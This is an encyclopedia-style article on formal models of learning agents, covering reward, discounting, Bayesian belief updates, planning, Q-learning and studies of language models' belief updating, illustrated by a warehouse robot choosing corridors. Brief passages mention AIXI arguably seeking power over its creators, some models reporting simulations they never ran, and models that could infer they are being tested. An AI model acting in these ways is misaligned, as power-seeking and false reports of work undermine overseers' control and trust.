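# Formal models of goal-directed agents that learn from the consequences of their actions

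## The agent, its environment and its goal

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, a goal-directed agent is a system that receives observations and selects actions to achieve a goal, such as reaching a place or raising a score. Formal models describe a repeated exchange in which the agent acts, its environment responds, and the agent observes the response and acts again. An agent that does not know beforehand how its environment will respond has to find out from the consequences of its actions.

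Engineers use these models to design controllers and game-playing programs. Theorists also use them to reason about AI systems more capable than any they could build and test. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, called it the best formal model then available for AI that surpasses human ability. How well it fits the systems that companies now train is contested.

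### Origins

The modern idea that a machine can have a purpose owes much to wartime engineering. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict from tracking data where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the difference between the current state of affairs and some other state. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) set out this idea and helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey four axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some numerical utility. Richard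 Bellman's dynamic programming, from the 1950s, dealt with long sequences of decisions by computing the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. Psychologists had by then studied trial-and-error learning for decades, and Alan Turing had sketched a "pleasure-pain system" for a computer in 1948. Bellman's mathematics and the study of trial and error developed mostly separately until they merged into modern reinforcement learning in the 1980s. In 2000 Marcus Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined decision theory with a universal method of prediction to define AIXI, an agent that considers every computable environment. He argued that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence amount to maximising some utility function, so studying goal-driven AI is enough. The definitions that follow come mainly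 from his line of work.

### Actions, percepts and histories

Time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment, which comprises everything that responds to the agent's actions, returns a percept $e_t$. In reward-based models, a percept consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor movements and packets of data sent over a network, and the observations are readings from cameras and other sensors. The reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a predefined goal. Discrete steps fit this example because the robot's electronics run at discrete frequencies.

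The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far:

$$h_{1:t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_t e_t$$

The part of it before step $t$ is $h_{<t}$. A policy gives the probability of each action after each history, and an environment gives the probability of each percept after each history and action:

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t}) \qquad\qquad \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}\, a_t)$$

Multiplying these terms step by step gives the probability of an entire history, which Kim and Lee (2026) write as $\nu^\pi(h_{1:t})$ in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. Changing the policy therefore changes the probabilities of the percepts as well as the actions, whereas a weather forecast does not change the weather.

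So far, the agent and the environment differ only in name, since each is a rule that turns a record of the past into the next output. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, observed that reward breaks this symmetry because it flows only from the environment to the agent. His reason for this was that people will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and they want to dictate what counts as good.

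The theory specifies the agent in less detail than the environment. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticize the field for having standard mathematical models of environments but no canonical model of an agent. The definitions above define the agent as whatever carries out the policy, and don't specify its memory, computing power or body. They also place the agent outside the environment, which suits a chess program but not an agent that is part of the world it models.

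### Reward, discounting and value

Reward is a number the agent receives at each step, $r_t \in [0,1]$ by the usual convention. An agent that runs forever could collect an infinite total under many different policies, which would leave no way to rank them. Discounting solves this by giving later rewards less weight. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return from step $t$ onward is

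$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ only keeps the result between 0 and 1. Without it, the sum can also be read as the expected total reward of a run that ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, as Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) point out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*.

The choice of $\gamma$ affects behaviour a good deal. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the first 29 steps carry 95% of the total weight, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the first 299 steps do, so an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ is nearly indifferent to a disaster forty steps away. Leike shows that if the weight of step $t$ instead falls as a power of $t$, the agent's effective horizon lengthens as it ages. His definition fixes the weight of each step regardless of the current time, so the agent always gives the reward at step 1,000 the same weight relative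 to the one at step 1,001.

Value is the return to expect from a given policy in a given environment after a given history:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\, R_t \mid h_{<t} \,\right]$$

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) illustrates the difference between value and immediate reward with a small example that uses rewards of 1 and 2, outside the usual range. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A perilous action gives a reward of 2 half the time, and otherwise the interaction ends with no reward. Both actions therefore have an expected immediate reward of 1. With $\gamma = 1/2$, however, always acting safely has value 1 and always acting perilously has value 2/3, because each perilous action also risks losing all later rewards.

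If the environment is known, it is clear in principle that the agent should follow a policy with the highest possible value. A deterministic policy of this kind exists when the sets of actions and percepts are finite, rewards are bounded and the discount function has a finite sum. If the environment is unknown, a policy that is excellent in one candidate environment may be poor in another, and Leike deliberately leaves open what "optimal" means in this case.

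### How much the latest percept reveals

Most work on reinforcement learning makes a simplifying assumption about the environment. In a Markov decision process (MDP) the latest observation contains everything relevant to what happens next:

$$\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}\, a_t) = \nu(e_t \mid o_{t-1}\, a_t)$$

The observation is then called the state. A robot arm in an empty cell comes close to this case if sensors measure the angle and speed of every joint.

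In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the world still has a state that determines what can follow, but the agent receives only clues to it. The standard example is the office robot of Kaelbling and colleagues, which has a map but cannot always tell where it is because a T-junction sometimes looks like an L-junction to its sensors. If the robot chose actions based only on its latest observation, it would take the same action in every place that looks the same. It has to use its past actions and observations to keep a probability for each place it might be.

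The general history-based setting drops the Markov assumption, so the next percept may depend on everything that has happened. For example, if a robot shares a warehouse with a second robot that is also learning, the second robot's next move can depend on any earlier encounter. Leike remarks that a learning agent is never Markov, so the MDP framework in effect requires the agent to be more powerful than its environment.

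Formally, this setting differs little from POMDPs, because any environment becomes a POMDP if each possible history counts as a state and the set of states may be infinite. But algorithms for MDPs typically rely on visiting each state many times and trying different actions there, whereas a history only grows, so no history occurs twice. An agent in this setting can learn only by applying what it found in one situation to different ones. This is one reason Wyeth and Hutter describe guarantees of optimality as hard to prove here.

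### Three ways to write a goal

Reward is the most common way to tell an agent what to do. A warehouse robot, for example, might receive 1 for each parcel delivered and 0 otherwise. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising the expected sum of a received number. A 2023 analysis by Michael Bowling and co-authors, summarised by Abel and colleagues, established exactly when this is true. If a goal is understood as a set of preferences over outcomes, a reward that depends only on the current state, action and next state can represent it if and only if the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth condition about time. Some familiar goals fail these conditions. The completeness axiom requires a preference or indifference between any two outcomes, which excludes anyone who holds that justice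 and happiness have no common measure. The independence axiom excludes goals in which certainty has value beyond its effect on the average. These restrictions matter little for parcel delivery, but they matter more for an agent meant to act on everything a person or a society cares about.

A utility function $u$ scores outcomes or whole histories directly, and the agent maximises the expected score $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}[u]$. The discounted sum of rewards is one such function. The utility function is part of the agent's specification, whereas rewards come from outside, through the percept. Wyeth and Hutter consider this difference potentially important for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it, and Wyeth and Hutter would like a wider class of agents whose goals a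 user can specify. This is a reason to develop the mathematics, but it leaves open which utility functions, if any, would be safe to maximise.

Scoring whole histories requires a value for histories that end. A sum of rewards gives them one by counting missing rewards as zero. If a designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that none is above zero, the best policy stays the same as long as the interaction can never end. If it can end, stopping early may become the best available outcome. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on this suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards.

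The oldest of the three forms is a target condition that the world should reach. Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism fits this definition, but a clock does not, because its motion is orderly but has no final condition. They admitted that the definition was vague, and computer scientists have since found more exact ways to write such conditions. In linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, a designer can require that every parcel eventually reaches the loading bay and that the robot never enters the packing area. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats such a formula as a function that assigns 1 or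 0 to an entire trajectory.

A target condition is a utility function with only two values, 1 if the condition is met and 0 if it is not, so the agent can maximise the probability of getting a 1. This form gives no credit for partial success. A robot that must deliver 100 parcels fails just as completely if it delivers 99 as if it delivers none. The form is also stricter than reward, because a single trespass after a million steps violates the condition "never trespass" but barely changes a discounted total of rewards.

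A compromise is the reward machine, a finite automaton that assigns rewards according to how far the agent has progressed through a task. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes it as procedural because it specifies how to reward the agent, whereas temporal logic specifies what should happen. Unlike temporal logic, reward machines cannot express conditions on an infinite sequence. However, Wyeth and Hutter note that there is often no optimal policy for goals that depend only on the infinite tail of a history.

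### A robot and two corridors

Suppose now that the warehouse robot carries one parcel per trip and can take either a long corridor or a short one. A trip through the long corridor is always worth 0.65, because the parcel arrives, but late. A trip through the short corridor is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.9 if the corridor's floor is dry and 0.3 if the floor is slick. The robot cannot see the floor, whose condition stays the same from trip to trip. Before the first trip, dry and slick are equally likely.

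In the terms above there are two actions, and the only informative part of a percept is the reward. There are also two candidate environments, $\nu_{\text{dry}}$ and $\nu_{\text{slick}}$, which agree about the long corridor and disagree about the short one. Because each trip starts afresh, the value of always taking the same corridor equals its average reward per trip, whatever the discount factor:

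| Policy | Value if the floor is dry | Value if the floor is slick |
|---|---|---|
| Always the long corridor | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Always the short corridor | 0.90 | 0.30 |

If the robot knows whether the floor is dry or slick, the problem is an MDP with a single state, about the simplest kind of decision problem. If it doesn't know, the problem is a POMDP whose state never changes. The robot should take the short corridor on a dry floor and the long one on a slick floor, but it can learn which floor it has only by taking the short corridor. A single trip can't settle which floor it is, because even on a slick floor the robot gets through three times in ten.

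## Updating beliefs from the results of one's own actions

The warehouse robot starts with equal probabilities for a dry and a slick floor, and updates them after every trip through the short corridor. The standard update rule is the Bayes filter, which has three steps. First, the agent predicts how its latest action changed the state of the world. Then it multiplies the predicted probability of each possible state by that state's likelihood, meaning the probability of what the agent observed if that state were the true one. Finally, it renormalises, dividing the results by their total so that they add up to 1.

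In a POMDP, let $b(s)$ be the probability that the agent gives to state $s$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, its new belief in a state $s'$ is

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

The sum is the prediction, the factor in front of it is the likelihood, and the denominator is the probability the agent assigned to the observation in advance. The agent starts the next step from the new belief and can discard the history, because the belief retains all the information from the history that is relevant to what will happen next.

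### The corridor, trip by trip

A trip doesn't change the floor, so the prediction step leaves the robot's belief unchanged and only the likelihoods affect it. If the first trip succeeds, the robot multiplies its two probabilities of 0.5 by the chances of success on each floor, 0.9 and 0.3. Dividing the results by their total of 0.6 gives a probability of 0.75 that the floor is dry.

| Trips so far | Weight of "dry" | Weight of "slick" | Probability of a dry floor |
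|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One success | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Two successes | 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 | 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 | 0.9 |
| One failure | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.125 |

Success is three times as likely on a dry floor as on a slick one, so each success multiplies the odds of a dry floor by 3. Failure is seven times as likely on a slick floor, so each failure divides those odds by 7. After two successes, one failure therefore lowers the probability of a dry floor from 0.9 to about 0.56. A trip through the long corridor is worth 0.65 on either floor and leaves the odds unchanged.

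Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the robot's belief depends only on how many trips succeeded and how many failed. The robot also should not expect its belief to rise or fall on average, which statisticians call the martingale property. If it expected a rise, it should already have raised its belief. Before the first trip, its belief is 0.5 and it expects to succeed with probability 0.6. Success would change its belief to 0.75 and failure would change it to 0.125, so its expected belief after the trip is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5. Researchers use both the martingale property and independence from order to test language models.

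The prediction step matters when an action can change the floor. Suppose the robot can mop the short corridor, and mopping dries a slick floor half the time. Mopping would raise the probability of a dry floor from 0.5 to 0.75 before the robot observed anything, and a successful trip afterwards would raise it to 0.9.

The same rule applies to beliefs about whole environments. If $w(\nu \mid h_{<t})$ is the probability the agent gives to environment $\nu$ before step $t$, then after action $a_t$ and percept $e_t$ it becomes

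$$w(\nu \mid h_{1:t}) = \frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)\; w(\nu \mid h_{<t})}{\sum_{\rho} \rho(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)\; w(\rho \mid h_{<t})}$$

where the sum runs over all the environments the agent considers. This formula needs no prediction step, because an environment is a complete rule for how the world responds, including how it changes.

### When beliefs converge on the truth

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two observers who have different priors and watch the same endless stream of data. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that the theorem applies if the first observer gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability for the second. Their forecasts of the entire future then converge, with probability 1 according to the second observer. If the second observer's probabilities are the true ones, the first observer's forecasts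 converge on the truth.

An agent meets this condition if its beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the real environment a positive prior probability. If that probability is 0.01, the agent gives every event at least a hundredth of its true probability, so it never rules out anything that can happen. In the corridor, the agent's beliefs converge quickly. Ten trips on a dry floor produce nine successes and one failure on average, and that result brings the odds of a dry floor to about 2,800 to 1.

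Without a grain of truth, the same arithmetic can make the robot confident in a false hypothesis. Suppose the floor is actually damp, and the robot gets through six times in ten. Neither of its hypotheses is right, but it will still become almost certain that the floor is slick and keep expecting three successes in ten, because a long record with 60% successes is more probable at a success rate of 0.3 than at 0.9.

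Even with a grain of truth, the theorem covers only forecasts of what the agent will observe given how it acts. A robot that always takes the long corridor predicts every reward correctly, but after a thousand trips it still gives a dry floor in the short corridor a probability of 0.5. A false initial belief may also persist. If the robot starts by giving a dry floor a probability of only 0.1, it expects 0.36 from the short corridor and may always take the long one, even if the short one is dry and worth 0.9. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which models agents that revise their beliefs about causes, includes a similar case of "perpetual delusion", in which the agent's action produces only evidence that fits its mistaken beliefs. An occasional trip through the short corridor would correct the robot's mistake, at the risk of a lost parcel.

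A grain of truth is harder to guarantee if the environment contains other learning agents. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) reviews the economic theory of this problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. If they also respond optimally, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nachbar then showed that players generally can't have beliefs with a grain of truth and also respond optimally after every possible history, including those that never occur. Thomas Norman's 2022 solution, which works for most but not all games, requires players to predict and respond well only along the path that play takes. Kang extends this result to language-model agents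 that sample a hypothesis about their opponents from their posterior and act on it. The proof assumes that the agents update as Bayesians, which has to be tested experimentally.

### Actions as interventions

The posterior over environments has no term for the probability of the agent's own action. The robot chooses a corridor using its history and perhaps a random draw, so its choice adds no information about the floor beyond what is in its history. In causal terms, the choice is an intervention, meaning that the agent sets the action itself, replacing whatever would otherwise have caused it. Some decision theories treat an agent's own choice as evidence about the world, but in control engineering and reinforcement learning the action only determines which probabilities apply to the next percept.

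Sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a record, do not automatically make this distinction. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the resulting error with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert learns that the opened box always contains the prize, which is correct as a prediction about the expert.

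Now the model takes the expert's place without knowing where the prize is. It picks each box half the time, as the expert did, and then reads its own pick as if the expert had made it. Whichever box it picks, it becomes certain that the prize is inside, although the chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. If $\theta$ is the hidden location of the prize, the mistaken and correct posteriors after action $a$ and observation $o$ are

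$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks the action as an intervention. The correct version omits $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert would have taken that action, because the prize was in place before the choice. If opening a box caused the prize to appear in it, the choice would determine where the prize is, just as mopping makes a dry floor more likely.

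The error can persist even when the agent sees the results of its actions. In a second example from Ortega and colleagues, one of five slot-machine arms pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Ortega and colleagues ran imitators of this expert for twenty rounds. Two of the three that treated their own past pulls as evidence settled mostly on a wrong arm, and one of these pulled the same wrong arm in 19 rounds. All three that treated their pulls as interventions came to favour the best arm.

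Failure did not correct the first group because a failed pull doubled the odds they gave to that arm being the best, relative to any one of the others. The lack of reward divides those odds by 3, but an imitator that mistakes its pull for the expert's also multiplies them by 6, because the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other.

A language model is in a similar position whenever it continues a conversation. The user's words are observations and its own words are actions, but both enter its context as text to condition on. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction to tacos, and then repeats its first answer. They expect the effect to be small when observations reveal most of the hidden information, and large when observations are ambiguous and the model can't gather more. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient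 Decision Policies with Guarantees* describes a related error in imitation learning for driving. A human driver brakes because of a hazard, and braking turns on a dashboard light. An imitator that sees the light may learn to brake whenever it is already on.

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called "counterfactual teaching". During training the model acts on its own choice, an expert then reveals the action it would have taken at that point, and the training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability. This requires an expert who can respond to situations the model has created. A fixed collection of demonstrations can't supply this, because each recording continues from the expert's action and not the model's. Ortega and colleagues left training from such collections as an open problem.

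An agent that uses software tools can get evidence about causes from its own actions only if it sets the variable whose effect it is testing independently of whatever normally determines that variable, a condition that *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) makes precise. Calling an outside program or writing to a database can meet this condition, but testing a conclusion by rephrasing the question to the same language model that produced it does not.

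### Tests on language models

Several recent studies compare language models' updates with those that Bayes' rule requires. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) used short texts, such as one in which a speaker names a favourite author. They measured how a model's probabilities for Shakespeare and Austen changed after the speaker mentioned a preference for social observers, and compared this change with the one implied by the model's own likelihoods. Over 6,460 such cases, the correlation between actual and required updates was higher in larger models and reached about 0.74. But every model updated too little, and for the models they list, the average update was 30% to 48% of the required size.

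The models had up to 14 billion parameters and were trained only to predict text. Imran and colleagues see a safety concern if the trend continues, because a model that updates well can infer more from small cues, including cues that someone is testing it.

Other experiments found errors in the opposite direction. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters up to 100 flips of a biased coin and compared their forecasts with the exact posterior. The smaller models often stayed too close to even odds, while the larger ones frequently went too far towards certainty. In a second task, the models saw a viewer's film ratings one by one, inferred which of four types of viewer had given them, and predicted the viewer's rating of one other film. Larger models identified the type better but didn't reliably predict the rating better. In *LLM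 sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), the models also overreacted to new data, which the researchers detected because the models' beliefs drifted predictably. In the repeated games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B's updates began at about the right size but became too small as play went on. The errors evidently depend on the model, the task and the length of the interaction, so no single correction would fix them all.

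Language models update their beliefs much more accurately when they reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models on 40 runs each of two tasks: the game of Twenty Questions, and an invented science in which the models chose experiments to identify a protein. Without reasoning, all five models gave the right answer a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, the models computed almost exact posteriors in the simpler version of the protein task, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent throughout. In a harder version, the likelihood has no formula and must be estimated by simulation. Models that could not run code identified the need for simulation, but some then reported results from simulations they had never run. When given code execution, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation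 and matched the ideal agent.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured how well players collect evidence separately from how well they use it. Players choose which of four buttons to press over 2 to 15 rounds, then say which one is biased towards red. The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games. The 46 people tested succeeded in about 61%, roughly the same as the best language models. In the eight models tested with and without extended reasoning, it reduced losses from poor use of evidence by 10.9 percentage points on average, but losses from poor choice of buttons by only 3.0.

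Models also violate the rules against order dependence and drift. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a model's final beliefs depended on the order in which it received the same evidence, whereas a standard statistical model reached the same final state regardless of order. In *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. This resembles the self-delusion in the two-box example. A model's own answers contain no new information about the question, so its probabilities wouldn't move at all if it treated them as interventions. The martingale property is a weaker requirement because it rules out only movement on average, but the model violated it too during the early answers.

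Language models give less consistent probabilities across conversations than within one. When Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events in separate chats, the answers contradicted one another in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 10%. A model that starts each chat afresh has no stored belief, unlike a Bayes filter, which carries its belief from one step to the next.

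### Bayesian in effect or in mechanism

A theoretical reason to expect language models to behave as if they were Bayesian is that text comes from many hidden sources, and a model that predicts it accurately must in effect infer which source produced the text. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) reviews the evidence. A 2022 analysis by Sang Michael Xie and co-authors showed that an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of simple random processes performs implicit Bayesian inference over them. In later experiments, small networks came close to exact posterior predictions on controlled tasks. These results concern particular kinds of training data and don't establish that a model performs Bayesian inference on an arbitrary prompt.

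Belief updates also do not require the model to compute a likelihood as a separate quantity. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecasting agent that searches the web and writes down a new probability and a summary of the evidence after each search. Murphy calls the updates "Bayesian-style" but adds that each one "is just an LLM forward pass", a run of the text through the network. In one trial, the agent forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by a certain date. Its probability fell from 0.65 to 0.28 at the final step without any new search result, because it had only then combined two doubts raised by earlier results. An ideal Bayes filter has no such delay, because it draws every conclusion from an observation as soon as the observation arrives.

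Murphy also tried explicit Bayesian updating on the same evidence. A language model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it weren't, and Murphy used the ratio of the two ratings as the likelihood ratio. On 80 questions, the best version scored 65.73 and the agent's own updates scored 70.38, on an index where 100 is perfect and always forecasting 50% scores 50. The test gave the explicit method an advantage, because Murphy chose the weight given to the evidence using the same 80 questions. Filbry and colleagues had supplied the probabilities for their protein task in the prompt, but this agent had to estimate how likely a page of search results was, and Bayes' rule carries any errors in those estimates into the updated forecast.

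*AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a system that generates and tests scientific hypotheses, reports a test in which explicit updating did better than the language model's own updating. The model started with a strong prior belief in a hypothesis, but its updated probability did not reflect that prior and was 0.51, about the same as guessing. Formally combining the prior with the evidence gave 0.74.

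A language model's forward pass can contain the parts of a Bayesian update. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend one of three flights and learn a user's preferences over five rounds. One version was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including its mistakes, and agreed with that assistant 84% of the time. Another was trained on the flights that users actually preferred and agreed with the assistant 69% of the time.

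Tsvilodub and colleagues could read approximations of the prior, the size of the update and the posterior from the middle layers of both models, more accurately in the first. Inserting a different prior into those layers changed the first model's recommendations, though no single layer or word position accounted for the whole effect. Transferring the first model's beliefs into the second made the second agree more with the ideal assistant, but still less than the first did. The original Gemma model, without either kind of training, performed near chance, and the researchers found none of the three quantities in its layers.

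## Choosing actions and learning which ones work

To choose a corridor, the warehouse robot needs a way to compare its options as well as a belief about the floor. It can plan, which means using a model of the environment to predict the consequences of actions before taking any. Or it can learn by trial and error to repeat actions that have brought high rewards, without predicting their consequences.

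### Looking ahead in a known environment

Bellman's dynamic programming works backwards from the end of a task. With one step left, the value of a state is the highest immediate reward available there. With two steps left, it is the highest total of an immediate reward and the average value of the states that could follow, which the agent has just calculated. Continuing in this way leads to the Bellman equation:

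$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The equation omits the factor $1-\gamma$ from the earlier definition of value, which changes the scale of the values but not the ranking of actions.

Suppose the robot can see that the short corridor is slick, and can spend one trip's time mopping it, which earns nothing and dries the floor half the time. With time for six trips and no discounting, mopping first leaves five trips, worth 4.50 through the short corridor if the floor dries and 3.25 through the long corridor if it doesn't. Mopping first is therefore worth 0.5 × 4.50 + 0.5 × 3.25 = 3.875. Six trips through the long corridor are worth 3.90, so the robot should not mop. With time for seven trips, mopping first is worth 4.65 and taking the long corridor every time is worth 4.55,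 so the robot should mop.

The expression in square brackets is the action-value $Q(s,a)$. An agent that has the correct action-values can act optimally without looking ahead by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

### Planning over beliefs

A robot that cannot see the floor still knows its own belief about it, so it can plan as if the belief were the state. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives the resulting equation, which has the same form as Bellman's:

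$$V(b) = \max_a \left[ \sum_s b(s) R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b,a)\, V(b^{a,o}) \right]$$

The term $b^{a,o}$ is the belief the agent will hold after taking action $a$ and observing $o$. An action can therefore have a high value because of the information it provides, even if its immediate reward is small. A policy that satisfies this equation is Bayes-optimal.

In the corridor, if $b$ is the robot's probability of a dry floor, it expects 0.3 + 0.6$b$ from a trip through the short corridor. For a single trip, the short corridor is better only if $b$ is above about 0.58. The robot starts at 0.5, so how many trips remain decides whether it should try the short corridor:

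| Trips left | Always the long corridor | Short corridor first, then the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 1.31 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.60 + 0.6 × 1.5425 + 0.4 × 1.30 ≈ 2.05 |

With two trips left, the robot takes the short corridor first and succeeds with probability 0.6. If it succeeds, it believes the floor is dry with probability 0.75. Its estimated chance of success in the short corridor is then also 0.75, so it uses that corridor again. If it fails, that estimate falls to 0.375, so it switches to the long corridor, where its chance of success is 0.65.

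With three trips left, if the robot tries the short corridor first and fails, it takes the long corridor for the other two trips, which are worth 1.30. If it succeeds, the short corridor is again the better choice, and the remaining two trips are worth 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 1.5425. The 0.84 is the expected value of the last trip after two successes, when the robot's belief in a dry floor is 0.9. Waiting until the second trip to try the short corridor would lower the total to 1.96, because the robot would have fewer trips in which to use what it learned.

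Ronald Howard introduced a theory of the value of information in 1966. Wei applies it by comparing the Bayes-optimal policy with a naive one that plans as if it would never update its beliefs. On every trip, the naive policy values the short corridor at 0.60 and the other route at 0.65, so the robot never tries the short corridor. The value of information is the difference between the two policies' expected totals, which is zero for one trip, 0.01 for two and about 0.10 for three. If the robot knew the floor's condition from the start, it would average 0.775 per trip, or 2.325 over three, so a perfect floor sensor would add at most 0.28 over three trips to what the robot can achieve without one.

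Planning over beliefs is hard mainly because it takes so much computation. An agent with ten actions and ten possible observations has 10²⁰ possible histories after ten steps. The exact problem is PSPACE-complete (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026, *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*), so computer scientists expect no fast general method for solving it. Practical planners simulate a sample of possible futures from the current belief. Exploration can also do permanent harm, unlike in the corridor example, where a failed trip loses only one parcel.

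### Learning from consequences without a model

Model-free methods adjust an agent's behaviour directly from rewards, without a forecast of what each action will do. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, stores an estimate of every action-value. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the agent changes one estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

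The term in brackets is the difference between the new evidence about the action's value and the old estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves.

Each corridor trip is a separate episode, so the term for future reward is zero. If the robot's estimate for the short corridor is 0.60 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, a success raises the estimate to 0.64 and a failure lowers it to 0.54. A Bayesian robot would move to 0.75 or 0.375, because its model allows only two success rates, 0.9 and 0.3. The Q-learner has no such model, and after one success it still rates the short corridor below the long one. If it always chose the action with the higher estimate, it would never have tried the short corridor. Designers therefore usually make a Q-learner act at random some of the time. In a finite MDP, the estimates converge on the correct values if the agent keeps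 trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

Policy-gradient methods change the policy itself. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. The basic update comes from REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_{<t})$$

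The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction of change in the parameters $\theta$ that makes action $a_t$ more probable. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected. A positive advantage makes the action more probable in similar situations, and a negative one makes it less probable.

Suppose the robot picks each corridor half the time and expects 0.625 on average. A success in the short corridor has an advantage of 0.375. If one parameter sets the choice through a logistic function and the learning rate is 1, the probability of choosing the short corridor rises to about 0.55. A failure there has an advantage of −0.625 and lowers it to about 0.42. The robot makes these updates without representing the floor.

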